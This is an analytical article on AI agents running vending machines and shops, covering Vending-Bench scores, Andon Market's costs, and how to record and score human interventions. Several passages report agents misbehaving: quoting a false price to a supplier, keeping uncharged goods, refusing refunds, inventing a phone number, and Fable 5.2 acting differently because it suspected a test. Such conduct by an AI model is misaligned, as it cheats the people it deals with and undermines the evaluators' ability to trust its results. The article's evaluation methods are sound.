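In the first results, now mainly of historical interest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,217.93 over five runs. A person who took the agent's role once, for five hours, finished with $844.05. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and Backlund and Petersson found that every model had runs that broke down.

Most breakdowns began when the agent assumed too early that a delivery had arrived. The supplier's confirmation gave an expected arrival date, and the agent treated the goods as delivered that morning. If they were due later in the day, the sub-agent found nothing to stock and reported an error.

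Sonnet never recovered from this mistake in its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days. After the failed restock, it wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced that it was closing. When the program kept charging the $2 fee, Sonnet treated the charges as theft and wrote to the FBI. It answered the automatic message to continue its mission by saying that the business was dead, and by the end it was sending empty messages.

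One remark from a person might have prevented all this. Backlund and Petersson noted that a human could have waited for the delivery email or checked the storage again later. Staff and customers at the real machines could make such remarks, but telling an agent the truth doesn't always work, as Claudius's invention of "Sarah" shows.

Agents could occasionally recover without help. In one run, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on a delivery email. It then restocked and made some sales, but a real machine would have been empty until then.

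### The newest results

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. Suppliers can overcharge or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. According to the agent's instructions, the company it works for "will not provide any additional help or support".

Scores have risen quickly. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By September, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,514.70, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428. These balances exclude the cost of running the model for a year, which was $810 for Astra and $104 for Sol.

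*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a 15 November post by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the latest standings, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at $16,484.21. Models may still have a lot of room to improve, because Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Andon Labs calculated that figure rather than taking it from a person's actual results.

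Some of the money came from conduct that a human supervisor might have stopped. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs also found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for, and that Opus 5.5 refused to give customers refunds. At one or more of the real machines, people reviewed outgoing emails and could have caught a false quote. Human approval can restrain such conduct as well as catch mistakes, so removing it can raise the simulated profit.

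### What a gap between simulated and real results can show

Subtracting a simulated result from a real one does not measure the value of human help. The Wall Street Journal's machine lost all its starting money despite human help, while agents in the simulation make thousands of dollars without any. The subtraction would give that help a negative value.

Futurism compared the newspaper's trial with Opus 4.6's simulated score and described the newer model as apparently a major improvement. It noted that the second result came from a simulation, but the model, the customers and the length of the trial also differed. The simulation covered a whole year and included no reporters asking for free goods.

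Costs differ just as much. The simulated site costs $2 a day, while rent for Andon Market works out at about $250 a day. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, says that both the shop and the Stockholm café were still losing money in September and points to high rent and staff wages. An agent could manage a shop like this better than it manages the simulated machine and still lose money.

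Simulated demand can be wrong even when it is based on real sales. Shi and colleagues simulated demand using the records of 99 machines belonging to a commercial vending company. In a test on 67 machines over eight weeks, the simulated total was within 0.7% of actual sales, but the weekly errors for individual machines added up to 47% of sales. The researchers did not test how customers react to price changes. The original Vending-Bench took its demand figures from GPT-4o rather than from sales records.

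An agent may also behave differently because it knows the shop isn't real. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in the November standings with $9,628.48. According to Andon Labs' account, relayed by 新智元, the model remembered the original paper and suspected that a supplier's closure was a set-up. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale prices and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of the poor result. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 suspected tests more often than its recent predecessors, and that Anthropic therefore finds its real-world behavior harder to predict.

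A gap between simulated and real performance is still a reason to look for its cause. If an agent keeps good stock records for a simulated year but loses track of orders in a real office, engineers can check whether the problem comes from the number of simultaneous requests, the customers or the people carrying the boxes.

### A comparison that would isolate the help

To measure how much one kind of help affects the results, someone would have to run the same agent in the same shop with and without that help, keeping the model, tools, starting money, suppliers, customers and length of the run the same.

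A simulation makes it fairly easy to test the effect of human help, and Backlund and Petersson have already used the method for other questions. They gave GPT-4o mini different starting balances, daily fees and amounts of memory, changing one setting at a time and running each version five times. Surprisingly, the agent sold no more when they abolished the daily fee, apparently because it got stuck waiting for the next day, and more memory made its results worse. The effect of human help may be just as hard to predict.

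A test of human correction could start with the misread delivery. In half of the runs, after the first failed restock, a person would tell the agent that the goods had not arrived and that it should wait for the email, while in the other half nobody would say anything. The difference between the average final balances would estimate the correction's value. Each half would need many runs, because breakdowns are irregular and a single lucky run could hide the effect.

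The effect of having a person approve payments would need a separate test. In one run of Vending-Bench 2, GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. A person who could block payments might have saved that money, but might also have delayed or refused good orders. Comparing final balances from runs with and without human approval would capture both effects.

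The person must follow a preset rule for when to step in. At the real machines, people mostly intervened when something had gone wrong, so the weeks with the most help may also have been the worst weeks. Comparing those weeks with quiet ones could make the help look harmful. Different kinds of help can also overlap. If an approver would have blocked a bad order anyway, correcting the agent beforehand adds no benefit, so an experiment should test the two separately and together.

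Researchers can't remove physical work completely, because the machine would be empty. But they could have the simulated worker make mistakes, such as coming a day late or miscounting one box in 20, and measure how much of the profit remained.

In a real office, the test would need two similar machines in the same building. Switching help on and off at a single machine would work less well, since the agent might write down a correction and follow it during the weeks without help. The operators would also have to let some bad decisions stand, perhaps up to a fixed loss.

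Andon Labs came close to this when it replayed the hiring of a clerk at Andon Market before and after a reminder about the previous employee. The replay isolated the effect of one correction on one decision, but did not measure how much such corrections add to a shop's profit over several months.

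## Deducting the cost of human work from reported profit

To find out whether an AI-run shop makes money, an owner has to put a price on everything that other people gave it for free. The calculation is:

Adjusted profit = reported profit − (unpaid hours × market wage) − inputs that others paid for + costs that exist only because the shop is an experiment

- Reported profit is the figure that the operators or the press give for income minus costs. Some accounts give only a bank balance, which falls when the shop buys stock, even if the stock is still on the shelf and worth something.
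- Unpaid hours are hours of work that the shop's accounts don't pay for, even if someone else does. Joanna Stern drew her newspaper salary while she filled the Wall Street Journal's cabinet, so her hours count.
- The market wage is what the owner would have to pay a stranger for the same job. It is much higher for repairing checkout software than for shelving cans.
- Inputs that others paid for include rent, equipment, model use and software work. Anthropic credits Andon Labs with building the hardware and software for its office shops, for example.
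- Experiment costs are expenses that an ordinary owner would never have, such as replaying a dismissal with seven different models.

It is easy to deduct the same cost twice. For example, if Anthropic charged the first office shop for physical labor, that cost is already in its reported loss. An engineer's time can count as unpaid hours or as software work, but not both. An experiment cost should be added back only if the shop's accounts included it.

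Kaia Rivera, a clerk at Andon Market, told the New York Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation", according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. She corrects Luna, the AI that manages the shop, during her paid shifts, so if the shop's accounts include her wages, they already include the cost of this help.

### One good day at the office shop

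Anthropic's second-phase report gives the revenue for only one day, $408.75. In the message containing this figure, the manager agent also banned prices with a margin below 50%. If everything sold that day at a 50% margin, the shop had about $204 left after paying for the goods. Deducting 8.5 hours of unpaid work at $24 an hour would reduce that to about zero.

The wage comes from a different business, Andon Market. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa*, a Polish article that relays the New York Times, reports that clerks there earn $22 to $24 an hour without health insurance. Some of the help in Anthropic's offices came from engineers, who cost far more. At an assumed $100 an hour, two hours of their work would have used up nearly all of the $204.

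The margin is a rule rather than a measured result. The Decoder reported a margin of a little over 40% on stress balls, the most popular custom product. If the whole day's sales had earned 40%, the shop would have kept about $164, enough to pay for just under seven hours of work. The agent may instead have meant a 50% mark-up on cost, which is a third of the selling price, and the shop would then have kept $136, or less than six hours' pay.

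Revenue that day was also exceptionally high. The message put it at 208% of the target, so the target was about $197. On a day that just met the target, a 50% margin would leave $98, which pays for about four hours of work.

Four hours might be enough to refill a few fridges with drinks, but it is less likely to cover receiving parcels, engraving tungsten cubes, checking purchases and sorting out disputes with customers as well. Whether the shop would still have made a profit after paying everyone depends on how long this work took, which Anthropic did not publish.

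### Do Andon Market's costs add up?

In April 2026, Observer reported Luna's estimate that its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, cost roughly $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000. Observer also reported that the shop had two full-time workers. A full-time job is about 173 hours a month, so at $22 an hour the two would cost about $7,600. Adding the $7,500 rent gives $15,100, which is $800 more than Luna's cost estimate and doesn't include goods or the AI model.

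The clerks may have worked shorter hours. Andon Market lists opening hours totaling 56 a week, or about 243 a month. With one clerk on duty at a time, monthly wages would be about $5,300, or $12,800 with rent. At least some shifts had only one clerk, since the employee whom the company later dismissed had opened the shop alone one Sunday.

But this leaves only about $1,500 a month for everything else. Even if the shop spent all of it on goods and sold them at twice what it paid, it would take in about $3,000, half of Luna's lowest estimate of revenue. So shorter hours alone can't explain the figures if Luna meant to include the cost of goods.

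Another possibility is that Andon Labs paid the rent separately. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes Business Insider's description of Luna's $100,000 as a limit "to create and stock the space", which doesn't mention rent. Without the rent, Luna's estimate would leave $6,700 a month after paying two full-time workers, enough to stock a small shop. Luna may also have left the cost of goods out of its estimate, or made a mistake.

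The same uncertainty affects Luna's break-even figure of about $500 a day, which bzh.life relayed from Bloomberg. Spreading $14,300 over a 30-day month gives $477 a day, so Luna may have divided its costs by the number of days. That calculation is correct only if the costs already include goods. If they don't, and half of each sale goes to suppliers, the shop would need about $950 in sales a day to break even.

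### The fall from $100,000 to about $60,000

Actual spending is a second check. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade article, reports that Luna took in about $20,000 over roughly five months. Over the same period, according to TIME's figures, its balance fell by about $38,800, to $61,186. If the sales money went into the same account, about $58,800 must have left it.

Paying one clerk at a time $22 an hour for the roughly four months the shop had been open comes to about $21,400. That and five months' rent would account for all the money spent, leaving nothing for stock or painters. Unless the published figures are wrong, someone else, presumably Andon Labs, must have paid at least part of the rent or wages.

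According to etailment, Andon Labs also had to pay Anthropic about $20,000 for Luna's use of Claude. Assuming this bill was separate from Luna's account, the table shows how the result depends on which other costs the account covered.

| Luna's account covered | Left for stock, decoration and other costs | Loss after adding model use and any missing rent or wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent and wages | Nothing | $58,800 |
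| Rent only | $21,300 | $80,200 |
| Wages only | $37,400 | $96,300 |
| Neither | $58,800 | $117,700 |

The first row is hard to believe because it leaves no money for the goods on the shelves. In the other rows, the adjusted loss is at least twice the fall in the bank balance. These figures exclude the engineers' work and the hours that people at Andon Labs spent supervising Luna. But they also count unsold candles and new furniture as worthless, which overstates the loss by whatever those things are worth.

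Entrepreneur, citing the New York Times, wrote in August that the shop was "down $62,000". The shop's account balance had fallen by about $39,000, but the amount left was very close to $62,000, so someone may have turned "down to" into "down". Alternatively, the newspaper may have included costs outside the account, since adding the model bill to the fall gives almost $59,000.

Revenue was also below Luna's estimate of $6,000 to $8,000 a month. The shop had $20,000 in sales over the roughly four months it was open, or about $5,000 a month.

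### When the model costs as much as the shop earns

The bill for the AI model that managed Andon Market was about as large as the shop's sales. If the shop had paid that bill itself, it would have had almost nothing left for goods, rent or clerks.

Mona's café in Stockholm has the same problem. Backlund told Observer that it took in about $1,068 in its first week, or roughly $150 a day. But Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that on most days the café now has fewer than ten purchases. On many of those days, the text that Mona's model reads and writes costs at least as much as the café takes in.

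Luna's bill comes to about $4,000 a month, far more than the $810 that GPT-6 Astra cost for a year in the simulated vending business. A real shop probably requires more model use, because Luna answers customers and staff, watches camera images and works around the clock. Leaving out the model's cost makes little difference to the simulated profit of about $15,000, but at Andon Market that cost is as large as the shop's total sales.

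Model use is also one of the easier costs to reduce. In the simulation, GPT-6 Sol earned almost as much as Astra and cost about an eighth as much to run. An owner could give routine messages to a cheaper model and save the expensive one for difficult decisions, but someone would then have to check the cheaper model's work for costly mistakes.

### Separating set-up and research from running costs

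Some of Luna's early spending went on things that should last for years, such as a mural and shelves. Charging their full cost to the first five months makes the business look worse than it is. Accountants usually spread such costs over the time the items will be in use. If decoration and fittings had cost $18,000, for example, spreading that over the 36-month lease would add $500 a month to the shop's costs.

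The same applies to help with signing the lease and obtaining permits, which Petersson described to Business Insider as part of the initial set-up. A new owner would pay for this work once, so it should not be counted as a monthly cost.

Supervision is harder to classify, because Andon Labs' staff read Luna's messages partly for research. An ordinary shopkeeper would not pay for a study of how an AI manager behaves, but might well need somebody to check its decisions. Etailment, citing Der Spiegel, reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labor law unless the employees watched for problems themselves. Time spent on those checks is a running cost, but the formula should include the research cost of writing about them afterwards only if someone has charged it to the shop.

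Software repairs are also a running cost. When a checkout tool broke, Luna reported it to the people at Andon Labs because it could not work around the fault. An ordinary shop also pays for software repairs, but an AI manager that can't take payments without its tools needs those repairs more than a clerk with a cash box does.

### One machine or a thousand

The cost of software work per machine depends on how many machines use the software. Y Combinator lists Andon Labs' team size as ten, though they also sell evaluations and run other trials. Suppose building and maintaining the vending software takes the equivalent of one engineer, at a total cost of $200,000 a year.

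| Machines sharing the software | Cost per machine per year | Cost per machine per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $200,000 | $548 |
| 7 | $28,571 | $78 |
| 1,000 | $200 | $0.55 |

With one machine, the software would cost more per day than the office shop took in on the day its manager celebrated. The second row is for seven machines, the number Andon Labs had in offices by August 2025. Together they had taken in only a little over $14,000 by then, half of what the software would cost for one machine for a year. With a thousand machines, the cost would hardly matter.

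It is therefore reasonable to leave most of the engineering cost out of an estimate for a large business, but not out of an estimate of what a trial earned. The figures for a thousand machines also depend on the same software working everywhere. New sites have different suppliers, taxes and customers, and engineers may have to adapt the tools for some sites.

Other work, such as reading customers' messages and restocking, grows with the number of machines. Restocking grows more slowly when machines are close together, because a driver who visits several on the same street spends less time traveling to each.

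### "Every vending firm pays people to restock"

People in the vending business could reasonably object to counting physical work at all, because every vending company pays people to fill its machines and nobody considers its managers incompetent for doing so.

Restocking is a normal cost of business, so relying on people to do it is not good evidence that an agent manages badly. For the same reason, the cost should be deducted from the shop's reported profit. An ordinary vending company pays its drivers before it calculates its profit. If an AI-run shop gets the same work free, its profit looks higher than that of a company doing equally well.

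Ordinary restocking might not cost much. In Shi and colleagues' simulation, which is set in China, each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan, or about $5. At that price, the office shop's $204 profit would have paid for about 40 visits. An Andon Market clerk earns $24 an hour, so $5 would buy only about 12 minutes of their time. But a half-hour visit at that wage would cost $12, so someone could have restocked several fridges that day and left most of the profit.

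The simulated machines sell standard products, whereas Anthropic's shop took special orders. Someone had to receive each unusual item, find out who had ordered it and perhaps engrave a logo on it. The ordinary cost of restocking is therefore a fair estimate of the labor cost of filling the fridge with drinks, but it is too low for much of what Claudius sold.

The defense of Claudius's skill is also limited because Claudius chose to accept those special orders, and a good manager would consider a product's handling as well as its purchase price. If Claudius sold a cube for $10 more than it had paid, but someone spent half an hour engraving and delivering it, the labor would cost $12 at Andon Market's top wage and the sale would lose $2. An agent that gets this labor free has no financial reason to decline the order.

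## Deducting decisions that people made or rescued

Valuing people's time at their wage leaves out most of the value of their decisions. At Andon Market's top wage of $24 an hour, a minute spent refusing a ruinous order costs 40 cents, but the refusal may save the business.

### A shop that makes $100 a week

Suppose an AI-run shop makes a profit of $100 a week. Each week there is a 5% chance that the agent tries something that would cost $2,000, such as ordering a pallet of drinks that nobody wants. Staff check every order and always stop this mistake.

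The shop reports an average profit of $100 a week. Without the staff, it would lose an average of $100 a week (5% of $2,000), which would reduce its average profit to zero. If the staff check 20 orders a week and spend a minute on each, their time costs $8. Deducting only their wages would therefore give a profit of $92.

Running the shop for half a year without staff might not expose the problem. The chance of 26 weeks without a mistake is 0.95<sup>26</sup>, or about 26%, and the shop would then make $2,600, the same as with help. The chance of exactly one mistake is another 36%, and the shop would still make $600. About six in ten such trials would therefore end with a profit, although the average profit is zero.

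The average also doesn't show the danger of an early mistake. If the shop started with $1,000, a $2,000 loss in any of the first nine weeks would put it in debt, and the chance of at least one such loss in that time is 37%. The owner might have to close the shop before it could earn the money back.

Nobody knows the real figures for the office machines or for Andon Market. To estimate them, the operators would have to record which decisions people stopped and what those decisions would have cost.

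### How to count each kind of help

For approvals, the number of orders that staff refused or changed is more informative than the number they checked, because checking 500 orders shows that the staff were careful, but not that the orders were good. Anthropic published a similar figure for refusals by its AI manager, Seymour Cash, which turned down about one in nine of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. It published no such figure for the people who approved purchases.

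Even if people checked the agent's orders and refused none, the long-run refusal rate may be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of no refusals in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*. After 60 checks without a refusal, the rate could still be 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 checks without a refusal.

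In the invented shop, after 26 weeks without a refusal, $2,000 mistakes could still occur in up to about 11% of weeks. At that rate, the shop would lose $120 a week without its staff.

This formula works only if the checks are independent and the person actually reviews each decision. Ten orders from one persistent customer are closer to one check than to ten. A supervisor who approves everything without looking will give the AI a perfect record even if it makes mistakes.

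After a correction, the operators should ask who noticed the mistake and whether the agent would have noticed it too. Suppose an agent believes a crate of ginger beer has arrived when it hasn't. Pointing out the error saves a day of confusion if the agent counts its stock every morning, but it might prevent weeks of empty shelves if the agent never counts.

Operators can test how much human help matters. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) proposes estimating its effect by intervening at random points while an agent works. The method needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so outsiders could use it on a commercial model. In a shop, staff who spotted an inexpensive mistake could toss a coin to decide whether to mention it. After enough tosses, they would know how often the agent recovers without help.

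A takeover should count as a failure when it happens. The agent keeps the credit for what it earned before, but later results come from a shop that people partly ran. If an engineer raises a price that the agent refused to raise, the next month's profit doesn't show that the agent can set prices. Some takeovers will be premature because the agent was about to fix the problem itself. Operators can note when they think this happened, but they should keep the takeover in the record.

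A reset starts a new run, and the operators should report every run. If a shop loses its first $500 and then makes $300 after someone refills the account, its results are a loss of $500 and a profit of $300. Operators who report only the latest run can easily pick a lucky one. Over three half-year runs, the invented shop has a 60% chance of at least one run without a mistake, even if nobody checks its orders.

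Operators should report results from before and after a redesign separately. A shop that loses $80 a week for 13 weeks and then makes $120 a week for 13 weeks has an average profit of $20 a week, which describes neither version. Engineers might also keep changing the instructions until they get a good month, then report that month. They can avoid this by announcing in advance when they will stop making changes and start measuring.

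Physical work, stand-ins and legal cover mostly affect costs or leave some ability untested, but they matter here when the helper makes a decision. The Stockholm baristas were there to make coffee, but they also corrected Mona by warning about the eggs. Someone playing a wholesaler also makes a decision by refusing an absurd order, even though nobody gave that person the job of approving orders.

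### Three ways to score a trial

Drug researchers have a similar problem. A patient testing a new painkiller may take a different one when the pain gets too bad. In that case, a low final pain score doesn't show that the new drug worked. ICH (2020), an international council that sets standards for testing medicines, tells researchers in its guideline E9(R1) to deal with such events when they define the question a trial is meant to answer. In its training slides, ICH calls them intercurrent events and gives "rescue medication" as an example.

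The guideline describes several ways to handle these events, and three of them suit AI-run shops:

- **The result with help as given** includes whatever people did. It shows how the shop performs with its present helpers.
- **The estimated result without help** is what the agent would have achieved alone. It is always partly a guess, because nobody saw it happen.
- **Any intervention counted as failure** means that a run succeeds only if nobody had to step in. It requires no guess, but it treats a small reminder as seriously as a $2,000 rescue.

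The table applies them to the invented shop and to two real cases: Luna's dismissal of an employee in August 2026 and the onion contract at Anthropic.

| Score | Invented shop | Dismissal | Onion contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result with help as given | $100 a week | The shop dismissed a worker who was late for most shifts | The agents canceled an illegal contract |
| Estimated result without help | $0 a week | The worker would probably have stayed | The agents would probably have gone ahead |
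| Any intervention counted as failure | 26% of half-year runs succeed | Luna failed when Andon Labs told it to look up its own policy | The agents failed when a colleague told them about the law |

The estimate for the dismissal is based mainly on how long Luna had already waited. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna let months pass without taking any contractual action. It might have acted eventually, perhaps after a customer complained about a locked door, but nothing suggests it was about to.

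Andon Market took in about $5,000 a month over roughly 243 opening hours, or about $20 an hour, so it probably lost about $23 in sales on the Sunday when the employee opened 68 minutes late. Andon Labs' reminder therefore added little to the shop's profit, but it revealed a serious weakness in Luna's management.

The onion contract also put little money at risk, and its main risk was legal. The person who approved Claudius's purchases might not have caught it in time, because it was a promise to sell onions to the engineer, and the shop would have paid nothing until January.

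Counting every intervention as a failure can be too strict. The reminder that came before Andon Labs' review of Luna's recommendation was a sign of failure, but the review itself was normal practice. Operators should decide before a trial which checks are a normal part of the job, because afterwards they will be tempted to excuse embarrassing interventions as routine.

An agent's score with help also depends on who is helping. The same agent may do well in an office full of attentive engineers and fail in one where nobody reads its messages. Quanticate, a company that works on clinical trials, explains that accepting intercurrent events as they come reflects real life more closely but makes the data more variable. It is therefore worth publishing the interventions alongside the score. ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, a summary of the drug guideline, lists a similar requirement to report the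 number and timing of intercurrent events in each group.

### Takeovers in driverless cars

From 2014, California required companies that tested driverless cars on public roads to report each disengagement, meaning each time the self-driving mode switched off because the technology failed or because someone had to take control for safety. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

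*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the best company testing autonomous vehicles in California in 2019 had 76 disengagements per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the disengagement reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

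One problem was that self-driving car companies counted driver takeovers differently. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that some left out takeovers they considered unnecessary. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attributes the inconsistency to a reporting rule that was too vague to produce uniform reports. A shop operator could similarly make its record look better by not counting the times a person rewrote the AI's order, on the grounds that the person was only being cautious.

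The law firm Fenwick argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020) that the counts also encouraged companies to test in easier conditions. Similarly, a vending machine that sells only cola to polite customers would need fewer rescues than one that takes special orders from reporters.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that any count of failures means little unless one knows how many opportunities there were to fail. Three interventions in 20 orders and three in 2,000 are very different results, so a shop should also publish its number of orders, customer messages and days of operation.

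Companies also did not have to report disengagements once they drove under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. An AI-run shop could create the same gap if its operators kept careful records during a trial and stopped when they declared it a real business.

California stopped requiring disengagement reports in April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report miles driven, system failures that make a test driver take over, hard braking during tests, and cases where a driverless car gets stuck in traffic and a person has to move it.

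According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a company reporting a stuck car must state how many minutes the car was stopped, what was tried before a person drove it away, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Shop operators could similarly record how long a problem lasted, what the agent tried and who else the problem affected.

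### Hidden operators and Amazon's reviewers

Robot researchers often run Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person, called the wizard, controls some of what a robot says or does while the people talking to it believe it is acting by itself. Andon Labs did something similar when its staff played Claudius's wholesaler, but they hid their role from the AI.

In *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, Riek (2012) reviewed 54 of these experiments from 2001 to 2011. Researchers limited what the wizard could make the robot do in 90.7% of them, but limited what the wizard could recognize in only 11%. A wizard who understands everything a visitor says makes the robot seem better at listening than any real robot would be. Staff who play a wholesaler can give the same advantage if they know what Claudius meant to order when its email is unclear.

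Only 3.7% of the experiments reported measuring the wizard's mistakes, and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand. Riek proposed new reporting guidelines in response. Shop trials need similar guidelines, because helpers make mistakes too. For example, Andon Labs was slow to handle refunds at one office machine, and the agent should not lose credit for that human failure. Staff who play a supplier should also have written rules for prices, delivery times and refusals, so that they don't unknowingly make the agent's job easier or harder.

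Amazon didn't publish its figures for human review in its Just Walk Out shops, and the role of the reviewers became disputed. Customers take what they want and leave, and cameras and sensors work out the bill. According to Retail Insight Network, The Information reported that people had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales in mid-May 2022, while Amazon's target was 20 to 50. In April 2024, Amazon announced that it was removing the system from its US grocery stores, and a popular explanation was that the system relied too much on human reviewers. Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, interviewed Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, under a headline that called this theory "overblown".

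*Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* reports that Amazon denied that people watched shoppers remotely. Amazon said staff might check "a small minority" of visits when the system was unsure what someone had bought, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*. It also argued that human reviewers are common in AI systems where accuracy is highly valued.

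Amazon denied that anyone watched live, but that leaves open how many sales were later reviewed by people. The two sides may also have been counting different work. Retail Insight Network describes some of it as data labeling, in which people mark up recordings so that engineers can improve the software. Unlike deciding whether a customer took one yogurt or two, labeling a video a week after a sale doesn't help with that sale.

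Even if people reviewed 700 of every 1,000 bills, as The Information reported, they may have agreed with the system on most of them. Amazon could have answered its critics by publishing how many bills reviewers changed before customers were charged, but USA Today's *How does Just Walk Out know what I'm buying?* reports that the company had declined to say even how many people did this work.

### A human manager would have help too

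A shop manager usually has an owner who approves large purchases, a lawyer to call and colleagues who point out mistakes. A fair comparison therefore gives the AI agent and the human manager the same help from the same people, under the same spending limits.

This comparison still requires counting interventions. Suppose a human manager of the invented shop would make the $2,000 mistake in 1% of weeks and the agent in 5%. With the same staff checking their orders, both would report a profit of $100 a week. Without those checks, the human would average $80 and the agent nothing. If both made the mistake equally often, the staff's refusals would show that the job needs a second person to check orders, but would give no reason to prefer a human manager.

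A record of human help should also separate help that the agent requested from help that people volunteered. A manager who calls a lawyer before agreeing to an unusual contract is doing the job well, and so is an agent that asks a person whether it may trade in onion prices. Claudius and Seymour Cash did not ask, and a colleague happened to step in. An agent that asks about everything would still be a poor manager, since it leaves the decisions to others.

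Lin and colleagues describe a study that compared crashes by driverless Waymo cars over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. They stress that the roads and conditions have to match as well as the distance. For Andon Market, the equivalent comparison would be with a human manager who had the same rent, street and $100,000.

### When approval hides a good agent

Mandatory approval can also make a competent agent look dependent. If a person has to approve every order, the agent cannot show that it would have done fine alone. The approver may be wrong, too. A cautious supervisor might stop the agent from buying a $15 six-pack of Irn-Bru for a customer who has offered $100, and the agent would then be marked down for a good decision.

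The operators can reduce this problem by asking someone else to judge the refused orders afterward, without knowing what the approver decided. They can also let some orders through unchecked. At the Wall Street Journal, Claudius could eventually make purchases of up to $80 by itself. In a shop with 20 orders a week, the operators could skip the check on two randomly chosen orders within that limit, risking at most $160 a week. They should not tell the agent which orders these are, in case it takes more care with them.

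If the unchecked orders turn out as well as the others, the operators have some reason to raise the limit. But 60 good orders for crisps would not show that the agent can be trusted with a $2,000 purchase. Until somebody tests larger orders, perhaps in a simulation, the result without approval remains uncertain, and the operators should report it as a range.

### What an intervention log could look like

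*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that testers let people help an agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as puzzles websites use to block bots. It also asks testers to "record precisely when, why, and how humans step in". In one test, the agent made up a phone number and nobody noticed until a later review. Testers should therefore be able to add mistakes to the log after a test ends, with the dates when the agent made each mistake and when someone found it.

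The hardest entry to fill in is what would have happened without the help. The operators know the most about this, but they may want the agent to look good. Lin and colleagues describe this conflict in the testing of driverless cars. An outsider should check a sample of these entries against the agent's messages and the payment records.

The rows below show one invented week at the imaginary office shop that sells ginger beer. A supervisor checked 22 orders that week, approved 21 unchanged and reduced one.

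| Date and time | Kind of help | What happened | Who noticed | Minutes | Likely result without help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 March, 10:14 | Approval, order changed | The agent asked to buy 200 crates for $2,400, and the supervisor cut the order to 20 | Supervisor, during a required check | 1 | About $2,160 spent on stock that the shop could not sell |
| 4 March, 15:40 | Correction | The agent told three customers that their drinks had arrived, and an assistant told it that they were due the next day | Assistant; the agent had not asked | 2 | The agent would have found the mistake in its stock count the next morning, with no money lost |
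| 6 March, 09:05 | Takeover | The agent kept selling cans for 50 cents less than they cost after two warnings, and an engineer raised the price | Customer, who told the engineer | 6 | A loss of about $30 a week; the run counts as a failure from this point |
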